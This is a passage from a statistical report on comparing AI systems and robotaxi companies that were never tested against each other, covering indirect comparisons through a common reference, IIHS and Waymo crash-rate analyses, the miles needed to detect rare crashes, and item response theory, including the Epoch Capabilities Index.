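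### Comparing through a common reference

Medical researchers often need to compare two drugs that no trial has tested against each other. If separate trials compared each drug with a placebo, the placebo can serve as a common reference. The usual calculation, the Bucher method, subtracts one drug's result against the placebo from the other's. With event rates on a logarithmic scale, the formula is

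log(A / B) = log(A / reference, in A's trial) − log(B / reference, in B's trial)

Suppose 10% of patients on drug A have a stroke, compared with 20% on the placebo in the same trial. In drug B's trial the figures are 3% and 5%. B has the lower stroke rate, but its patients were at much lower risk to begin with. A's stroke rate is 0.5 times the placebo rate in its trial, and B's is 0.6 times, so the estimated ratio of A to B is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Patients on A should have about 17% fewer strokes than similar patients on B.

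This estimate includes the uncertainty of both trials. If each log ratio has a standard error of 0.1, their difference has a standard error of 0.14, and the 95% interval for the ratio of A to B runs from 0.63 to 1.10. Both drugs would clearly be better than the placebo, but the trials would not show which drug was better.

The method assumes that each drug's effect relative to the placebo would be the same in the other trial. *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* lists ways this assumption can fail. For example, the trials may differ in how they measured outcomes or in their mix of patients who respond especially well or badly. The effect must also be stable on the chosen scale. A drug that halves the risk of stroke prevents ten strokes per 100 patients when the risk is 20%, but only two when it is 4%.

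An older AI model can serve as the placebo if somebody runs it on both developers' tests. For robotaxis, human drivers in the same places can fill that role. Anything that multiplies every system's failure rate by the same factor, such as a stricter outcome rule, then cancels out. But in the example of developers A and B, using the older model that fails on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones would give the wrong answer. A's failure rate is 1.25 times the older model's on A's test, and B's is 1.52 times the older model's on B's test. The formula therefore gives 0.82, suggesting that A fails 18% less often than B. The assumption of stable relative effects does not hold here, because the older model is relatively good at hard tasks and B's test has more of them.

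An observer can adjust for such differences before comparing the systems, but needs detailed data. *Between Rigor and Relevance*, a critique of the European Union's guidelines on indirect comparisons, notes that the available methods require individual patient records from at least one of the drug trials. The methods also work only if the researchers have identified every feature that changes the drugs' relative effects. For AI systems, the equivalent of patient records would be results for each task.

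When systems share a reference, the observer needs to account only for features that change how well each system does relative to it. Comparing them without one requires a much stronger assumption, that the observer has accounted for every feature that affects success, including those that make a test harder for all systems alike. *Regression augmented weighting adjustment for indirect comparisons in health decision modelling* says this requirement may be too strict to be realistic, even for clinical trials with detailed records. Comparing two developers' headline rates relies on the same assumption, usually without any adjustment.

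### Do rankings carry over better than scores?

A harder setting may lower every system's score but leave their order unchanged, so observers may be able to predict how systems will rank in a new domain even if they can't predict the scores. This helps only if the systems originally took the same test, because scores from different tests don't provide a ranking.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that models which do better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also tend to do better on other image tests, although their accuracy on ImageNet does not reliably carry over to those tests.

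*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used agents' results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict their scores and ranks on the whole benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores under favourable conditions, but only 65% when the agents ran in harnesses that were new to the prediction method. New harnesses affected the predicted order less, and about 90% of pairs of agents were still ranked correctly.

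This is good evidence that a ranking needs fewer tasks than an accurate score does. It is weaker evidence about a change of domain, because the tasks used for prediction came from the same benchmark as the rest. A change of harness can also reorder the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked on the same tasks across different harnesses, with 1 as perfect reliability. Reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests them on websites. Ndzomga's predicted rankings were still accurate on Online-Mind2Web, with a rank correlation above 0.9. These results are compatible because a few tasks can be enough to predict how agents rank in their present harnesses, but not how the underlying models would rank in another.

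Rankings are most stable when the new tasks resemble the old ones. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), about 93% of pairs of systems kept the same order on new tasks of the same kinds. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 language models on tests written in Swedish and on stand-ins from a general knowledge benchmark. The two rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs for Swedish school questions, but on only about 75% for facts about Sweden. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so 75% is not very high.

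A pooled ranking can be stable even if rankings differ between domains. *LivingArena* (2026) changed the weights of six subject areas and found that no model moved by more than one place overall, although the rankings within subjects varied substantially. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranked models by how easily training on harmful data makes them misbehave. Rankings from 13 sets of training data had an average correlation of 0.80, but the correlation between the rankings from one medical set and one mathematical set was only 0.33. *CoEval* (2026) compared six models in four domains, and the model with the best average came first only in legal analysis.

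When systems have different strengths, rankings change and indirect standardisation fails. *Position* (2026) compared more than 1,000 pairs of models on ten benchmarks. Rankings of language models tended to be stable, perhaps because the leading ones are built in similar ways. Rankings on tabular data were less stable because two very different types of method did best on different datasets. Unequal preparation can also reorder models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two related mathematics tests ranked models differently, but the rankings agreed much better after every model had practised on the type of task in each test.

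Models ranked close together are the most likely to change places. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared 210 pairs of speech-recognition models and simulated repeating the test. With new speakers of the same 50 languages, 201 pairs kept their order in at least 97.5% of the simulations. With new languages as well, only 183 did, and the models in each of the other 27 pairs were within four places of each other. A high rank correlation can come mostly from strong models beating weak ones, so it is little help to a customer choosing between the top two.

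## Can robotaxi crash rates be adjusted for where the cars drive?

Researchers can adjust Waymo's crash rate for many of the differences between its driving and local drivers', because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in each city. After adjustment, its cars crash much less often than human drivers on comparable roads. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates or rank them against Waymo. Comparing each company with local human drivers wouldn't fully solve the problem of different cities, since recorded human crash rates also vary greatly between cities, partly because police record crashes differently.

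### From federal reports to a crash rate

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published a comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA, from July 2021 to December 2024, and discarded most of them.

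| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving a Waymo car with no human driver | 64 |

The largest cut, from 736 crashes to 159, corrects for a difference in reporting rules. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

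Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which together make up 22% of the 736 crashes.

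The result depends on which Waymo crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower). Counting all 372 Waymo crashes gives 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate for police-reported crashes alone.

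The judgements were subjective and relied on descriptions the companies had written, often with details blacked out, but a few wrong judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. Waymo would have matched the human rate only if 203 of its 372 crashes had been reportable, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had rejected and found them in 16%, across all companies. If that share also applied to Waymo's rejected crashes, and all of those should have been counted, its rate would still be 44% below the human rate. Counting only the "yes" cases would put it 88% below.

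NHTSA raised its reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, so researchers should have fewer reports of trivial crashes to read. A company's total number of reports could therefore fall after that date even if its driving did not improve.

### Which roads, and who was in the car

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and mileage from the human data. This allows a fair comparison on other roads, but it can't show how Waymo's cars would perform on freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' crashes happened.

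They also matched the cities. The rates below are per million miles.

| City | Waymo, all crashes | Humans, all crashes | Difference | Waymo, injury crashes | Humans, injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | 0 | 1.42 | −100% |
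| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result because it comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles (mileage from Collision Repair Mag). With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

The overall figure of 68% compares Waymo and human driving across slightly different mixes of cities. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while the human total weights each city by its share of human driving. With Waymo's mix of cities, the human rate is about 3.8 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67% lower. Differences between the four cities therefore explain almost none of the gap.

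Differences between roads within a city could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. These figures suggest that Waymo drove more on slow streets and at night, but nobody has published either side's mileage by speed limit or time of day to confirm it. If slow streets have fewer crashes per mile, part of Waymo's advantage comes from using them. More night driving would probably raise Waymo's crash rate, because crash rates tend to be higher late at night.

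A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants to injure, so it will have fewer injury crashes than a human driver who drives equally well. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty, and 25 of those were in crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied cars. The service has grown, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 still carried no passenger.

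The injury total also leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would have been 72% below the human rate instead of 81%.

### How Waymo matches the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers use the same federal reports but avoid judging minor crashes one by one by focusing on injuries and deployed airbags, which are easier to identify in both sets of data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, matches the human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. The benchmarks come from earlier work by Scanlon and colleagues, who combined police records with estimates of how far people drive.

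City averages can still mislead, because a robotaxi service may spend most of its time in a few busy districts. Chen and colleagues developed a "dynamic benchmark" to correct for this. It divides each city into small areas and calculates

human benchmark = sum over areas of (area's share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate in that area)

This method standardises human crash rates to Waymo's own mix of driving locations. If 80% of Waymo's miles were downtown, where humans had 5 crashes per million miles, and 20% were in suburbs, where they had 2, the human benchmark would be 4.4. If human driving were split evenly between the two, the ordinary city average would be 3.5.

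The method can't adjust for time of day. Chen and colleagues found higher crash rates late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't tell how much of the human driving in each area happened at night. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that aren't reported to police. It assumes a national figure of 32% for every city, although it acknowledges that the share may vary between them.

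Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations have agreed on a list of good practices for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Under RAVE, researchers should match the human data to the robotaxi's driving conditions, use comparable definitions of a crash, examine several levels of severity and make their results reproducible. People from both Waymo and IIHS helped write the list, so the IIHS study's approach is not entirely independent of Waymo's, although its calculations are.

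RAVE also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Journalists usually quoted California's disengagement figures in the second form, as miles per disengagement. Suppose one robotaxi drives 1 million miles per crash in an area where humans drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 in an area where humans drive 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

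Researchers must also use the same unit for robotaxi and human crash rates. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Robotaxi companies normally count their own crashed vehicles, so if their rate were compared with the 1.9 figure, a robotaxi that crashed as often as the average human-driven vehicle would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often.

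By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that caused any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The rates below are per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Waymo, injury crashes | Humans, injury crashes | Difference, injury crashes | Difference, airbag crashes |
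|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −77% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −92% |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. Without the correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures need no such correction. They also reduce much of the concern about empty cars, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. If empty seats explained most of the reduction in injuries, the reduction in airbag crashes should be much smaller than the reduction in injury crashes, but it isn't.

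These results compare Waymo with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. It is too easy a standard for judging whether Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person, but researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such people without knowing how many miles they drive.

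### Are local human drivers a stable yardstick?

Two companies in different cities could be compared indirectly by measuring each against local human drivers, but only if the same software would show about the same advantage over humans in every city. Waymo's results across cities offer a way to test that, since one company operates all the cars.

The human benchmark is not a reliable basis for comparing injury crash rates between cities. Waymo's rate is about 0.35 times the human rate in Los Angeles and 0.10 times in San Francisco. If these were two companies, the indirect comparison would suggest that the one in Los Angeles was 3.5 times as dangerous, although its cars would have only 1.3 times as many injury crashes per mile. The rest of the difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco. Waymo has had more than 50 injury crashes in each city, so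 chance can't explain a gap this large.

In Waymo's figures, San Francisco also has the largest injury reduction of the three cities with the most mileage, but in the IIHS study it has the smallest reduction in all crashes. Two differences between the human benchmarks probably explain most of this discrepancy.

Cities also differ in which crashes the police record. In the IIHS data, 53% of the human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, although the human injury rates were almost the same. Many minor crashes in San Francisco probably never enter the police data, which makes human drivers there look better. Waymo (2025) also warned in its data release notes that Californian police records systematically under-report crashes that damage only property. Arizona's lower reporting threshold of $300 would widen the gap. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury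 crashes, the difference between cities almost disappeared, with reductions of 76% to 81% in the three larger samples.

The benchmarks also differ in the area they cover. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its human injury rates are 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, very close to the 1.33 and 1.73 in the IIHS study. In San Francisco, however, the rate is 4.56, compared with the IIHS study's 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urbanised area, while Waymo's gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are dense and have many more injuries per mile. The IIHS study may therefore understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco considerably.

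Airbag crashes are a better measure. In the three cities where Waymo has driven more than 60 million miles, its airbag crash rate is 0.16 to 0.23 times the human rate, and chance could explain the differences between cities. The reductions are larger in Austin and Atlanta, but the rates there imply only about five and two Waymo crashes, respectively. Airbags rarely deploy when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, though, so a company whose cars drove well around other cars but badly around pedestrians would look safer than it is.

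A comparison that measures two companies against local human drivers should therefore start with airbag crashes and use tens of millions of miles from each company. Even then, a company whose ratio to the human rate is 1.4 times its rival's may be just as safe, because Waymo's own ratios differ by that much between cities. For injury crashes, even a threefold difference could come from the choice of city.

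### Can Waymo be ranked against Tesla or Zoox?

Only Waymo voluntarily shares its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so nobody outside the companies can produce a reliable ranking. The IIHS study found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but neither count could be converted into a rate. Ten crashes would give Zoox the same rate as human drivers if its cars had driven 2.5 million comparable miles, and the same rate as Waymo if they had driven 7.8 million.

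A mileage total would not be enough either, because the companies drove in different places. Of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes, 78% were in San Francisco and 88% were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 39% and 48% of Waymo's. Nearly all of Cruise's crashes were also in 2023, while almost three-quarters of Waymo's were in 2024, when Waymo may have been using better software.

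Tesla has a different problem, which is that it has driven too few miles without human supervision. It had driven only about 380,000 by July 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS*. Over that distance, a car would have about 1.5 reportable crashes at the human rate in the IIHS study and about 0.5 at Waymo's rate. An average human driver would have a 21% chance of driving that far without a reportable crash, and a Waymo a 61% chance, so even a crash-free record would have been unremarkable. Tesla could not have been ranked on those miles even if it had published every detail of them.

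Tesla's better-known safety figures describe cars with driver assistance, which a person must supervise at all times, so they measure the driver and the software together. Electrek points out that Tesla has not submitted its internal figures to independent scrutiny. The Autopilot figures also have the mismatch in road types that Goodall described.

Suppose Tesla drivers crash 0.2 times per million miles on freeways and 0.6 times on other roads, and Autopilot makes no difference to either rate. If 95% of the miles with Autopilot are on freeways, the published rate with Autopilot will be 0.22. If only 30% of the miles without it are on freeways, the rate without it will be 0.48. Autopilot will then seem to prevent 54% of crashes, even though it has no effect. Drivers' ages can have a similar effect if the people who use Autopilot most belong to age groups that crash less often anyway. An outsider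 could correct for both, but only with crash rates and mileage for each type of road and age group.

IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in April to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. In July, IIHS researchers added that the figures should separate driverless from supervised driving. An industry association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios reported that legislation in Congress had stalled. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, but not by type of road.

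### Comparing crash types without mileage

The federal reports can still show what kinds of crash each company has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares each crash type's share of automated-car crashes with its share in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company.

Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to August 2026, of which 828 fell within the years covered by the human data. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes into standard types based on their descriptions. To deal with minor crashes, the study used two main severity tests. One required an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag, and the other was a written version of the "reasonable person" question. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under both tests and several variations of them.

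Two differences between driverless cars and human drivers remained. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for humans, and single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share. Other apparent differences came from the way companies operate. Crashes while reversing looked ten times as common among automated cars when any tow counted as a sign of severity, but that difference disappeared when only tows of the other vehicle counted. Companies often tow their own cars, even when the damage is slight, because the automation can't restart.

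A company's mix of crash types doesn't show how often it crashes. Suppose one company has 100 crashes per million miles, 5 of them involving a single vehicle, and another has 10, 2 of them involving a single vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the first company's total, 5% against 20%, but it has two and a half times as many of them per mile.

Jang came closer to a crash rate with a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. It assumes that cars are struck from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, so the number of times a company's cars are struck can stand in for their mileage. The method divides the number of times the cars strike another car by the number of times they are struck. Human drivers as a group have a ratio of exactly 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. Driverless cars had a ratio of 0.12, or about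 one strike for every eight times they were struck. The IIHS data give a similar result for Waymo, whose cars struck another car twice and were struck 13 times in two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

The assumption would fail if robotaxis braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often than usual. The ratio would then look better as their driving got worse. Waymo's mileage makes it possible to check for this. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but it gives no sign that Waymo's braking causes extra collisions. Nobody can check this for the other companies without their mileage.

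The study also measured the effect of empty cars. Among the more severe crashes, 65.6% of the human ones involved an injury, compared with 28.1% of the driverless ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This correction isn't perfect, because trips with passengers may follow different routes and happen at different times than empty trips.

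The method is of limited use for ranking companies so far. Only 121 of the driverless incidents in the comparison came from companies other than Waymo, and only 50 of those met the stricter test of severity. When Jang left out Waymo, the dominant company, the rear-end ratio was 0.14, with a wide confidence interval of 0 to 0.45. That is good evidence that the other companies' cars strike from behind less often than they are struck, but it isn't enough to tell whether they do so more often than Waymo's.

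Language models also introduce errors. Claude agreed with the structured data on the type of crash 74% of the time. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other car. Claude identified only seven of these, apparently because the companies' descriptions suggested otherwise. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end ratio. This kept companies from improving their results by describing their crashes more flatteringly.

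### Borrowing evidence from other cities

A second approach helps when a company has driven too little in one city to give a reliable rate there. Insurers face this problem whenever a robotaxi service opens somewhere new. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapted a standard insurance method that blends a city's own record with the average of all cities:

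estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the city accumulates mileage. Jang applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles. The last column of the table shows the results recalculated with a different estimate of each city's mileage.

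| City | Crashes | Own rate | Weight Z | Blended estimate | Own rate, revised mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 | 5.0 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 | 5.7 |

Austin has the highest rate but little mileage, so the method gives Austin's own record a weight of only 12% and moves the estimate most of the way to the average. The low weight was justified because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage, and the estimate for Austin was too low. Jang assumed that each city's share of recent miles equalled its share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which overestimates mileage in Phoenix, the oldest service, and underestimates it in newer ones. Jang's estimate for Austin is 7.3 million miles over the whole period, but Waymo's later totals imply that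 its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026 alone.

The last column instead gives each city its share of the miles added in that half-year. This makes the highest rate 1.6 times the lowest, rather than 3.5 times. The change suggests that much of the apparent difference between cities came from the mileage estimates, though the correction may go slightly too far because the crashes began in June 2025.

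An ordinary average treats all cities as equally relevant, so Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with a similar operating domain. A neural network learned to describe small areas by their roads, population, land use and human crash history, so that places with similar human crash rates received similar descriptions. By these descriptions, Boston was much like San Francisco, and Denver was most like Austin and Phoenix.

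Jang tested the similarity scores by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Allowing crash rates to differ between cities worked far better than assuming one rate for all of them, but adding the similarity scores brought no detectable improvement. Simulations suggested that even if the scores were right, it would take about 12 cities to have an 80% chance of detecting the scores' advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

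The predictions for new cities also look too low. The central estimates were 1.2 crashes per million miles for Boston, 1.0 for Denver and 0.7 for Miami, compared with 2.9 to 10.2 observed in other cities. This is probably because the prediction formula leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by roughly six. Restoring that factor would give about 7, 6 and 4 crashes per million miles, which are within the range observed elsewhere. The prediction ranges were already very wide, from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami, so an insurer would learn little from them before the cars had driven in those cities.

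Borrowing evidence in this way could eventually help compare two companies that have no city in common, by estimating how each would perform in the other's cities. But all the data so far come from Waymo, and the method, like an ordinary crash rate, requires each company's mileage.

### How many miles do rare crashes require?

Even perfect matching can't make up for too few miles, especially for the worst crashes, which are the rarest. If a company's true rate is r crashes per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3. A company with no crashes in m miles can therefore be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/m, a result called the *rule of three*.

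The federal reports showed no fatal crashes involving automated cars during the IIHS study. For Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been almost three times the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out a rate as high as the human one.

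Comparing two robotaxi companies takes longer, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one crashes twice as often as the other, both must drive far enough for the safer one to have about 23 crashes and the other about 46. The table applies this to a company as safe as Waymo and a rival with twice its crash rate. The human and Waymo rates are per million miles. Those for reportable and fatal crashes come from IIHS, and the others come from Waymo.

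| Outcome | Human rate | Miles without a crash needed to show a lower rate than humans | Waymo's rate | Miles each company needs to reveal a twofold difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 | 0.7 million | 1.28 | 18 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 | 80 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.011 | 2.1 billion |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million | not published | unknown |

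Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles were about 2% of the miles needed for even the easiest comparison in the last column. Comparing safer cars takes more miles because they crash less often. If two companies had serious-injury rates about as low as Waymo's, one rate could be twice the other for years before anyone could tell from those injuries alone.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS study, its 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes, so Waymo would be clearly better than human drivers only if it had had none or one. Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software versions, since each version alone would have too few. Its rate of serious injuries or deaths therefore covers several years of different software, and a dangerous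 change in the latest version could take a long time to affect that rate noticeably.

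## How can systems that took different tests be put on one scale?

An outside observer can compare two systems that have never taken the same test if other systems link the tests. *Item response theory*, a family of statistical models that psychologists use for exams, uses these links to estimate every system's ability and every test's difficulty together. It can correct for differences in test difficulty, but it can't recover results that developers chose not to publish.

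### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the *Rasch model*, published by Georg Rasch in 1960. It uses odds instead of percentages. A system that solves 80% of tasks succeeds four times for every failure, so its odds are 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*, is 1.39 for a success rate of 80%, 0 for 50% and −1.39 for 20%. The model is

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

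A system has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the system's ability. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. Raising the chance from 50% to 60% takes about the same increase in ability as raising it from 90% to 93%.

Suppose developer A reports a score on test X and developer B reports one on test Y. An older model, C, took both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all the tasks within each test are equally hard.

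| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (log-odds 1.39) | not taken |
| B | not taken | 60% (log-odds 0.41) |
| C | 50% (log-odds 0) | 20% (log-odds −1.39) |

C's log-odds are 1.39 lower on Y than on X, so Y is 1.39 units harder. A is 1.39 units better than C on X, and B is 0.41 + 1.39 = 1.79 units better than C on Y. B is therefore 0.41 units better than A, although its published score is 20 points lower. The model predicts that A would score 50% on Y and that B would score 86% on X. Medical researchers use the same calculation to compare two drugs that were each tested against a placebo, except that they use event rates where this example uses odds.

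An indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one. If each test had 500 tasks, the 95% interval for B's lead would run from about 0.01 to 0.80, which is just enough to distinguish B from A. If A and B had both taken Y, the margin of error would have been 0.25 instead of 0.40. With 100 tasks in each test, we could not tell from the indirect comparison which system was better.

Without C, we could not tell whether A or B leads. A would lead by 0.98 units if X and Y were equally hard, but B would lead by 2.02 if Y were three units harder than X. Both possibilities fit the two published scores perfectly, and running more tasks on either test would not distinguish them.

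### What has to be connected

Suppose a drawing has a dot for every system, a dot for every test, and a line wherever a system has a result on a test. An observer can compare two systems only if a path of lines connects them. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* that the usual estimates do not exist if the drawing falls into separate pieces. Connection alone isn't enough, because a system that solved every task it attempted would have no finite ability estimate. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties have meaning, since adding 5 to all of them changes none of the predictions, so somebody has to choose a zero point.

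A small share of the possible results can connect a large collection of systems and tests. Peng and colleagues study tests in which each person answers a random selection of questions. By their formula, 1,000 systems and 1,000 tests would usually be connected once somewhat more than 0.7% of the possible results existed. But developers don't choose tests at random. Makers of coding agents and makers of medical systems could each publish hundreds of results with no test or model in common.

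Longer paths are also less precise. If each score has a margin of error of 0.2 log-odds, a path through one shared model uses four scores and has a margin of 0.4. A path through two shared models and a third test uses six scores and has a margin of about 0.5.

### Adding a slope

The Rasch model assumes that extra ability helps equally on every test. The *two-parameter model* drops this assumption by giving each test or task its own slope, which psychologists call its discrimination:

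log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

When a test has a steep slope, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in scores, so accounting for slope can reverse the comparison between A and B. Suppose Y's slope is twice X's. C's log-odds of −1.39 on Y then put its ability only 0.69 units below Y's difficulty, and B's log-odds of 0.41 put its ability 0.20 units above. B is therefore 0.90 units better than C. A is still 1.39 units better than C, so A leads B by 0.49.

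The scores of A, B and C aren't enough to determine which slope is right, but adding the scores of a second older model, D, could be if it also took both tests. If D scored 70% on X, it should score about 37% on Y if the slopes are equal and 58% if Y's is twice as steep. One shared model is enough to link two tests only if the observer already knows their slopes.

Slopes also change what a score means on a single test. In the Rasch model, two systems that take the same test and solve the same number of tasks get the same ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, tasks with steeper slopes count for more, so, as *Position* points out, two systems with equal accuracy can get different estimates. This may matter little when all the systems take the same large test. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) fitted both models to agents' results on SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted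 better, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the two-parameter formula to language models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a model's overall score on each benchmark instead of its results on individual tasks, which developers often don't publish. The formula is the same as before, rearranged to give a score:

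score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index that combines 41 benchmarks and links them through models tested on several of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable it is. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to those two.

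Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
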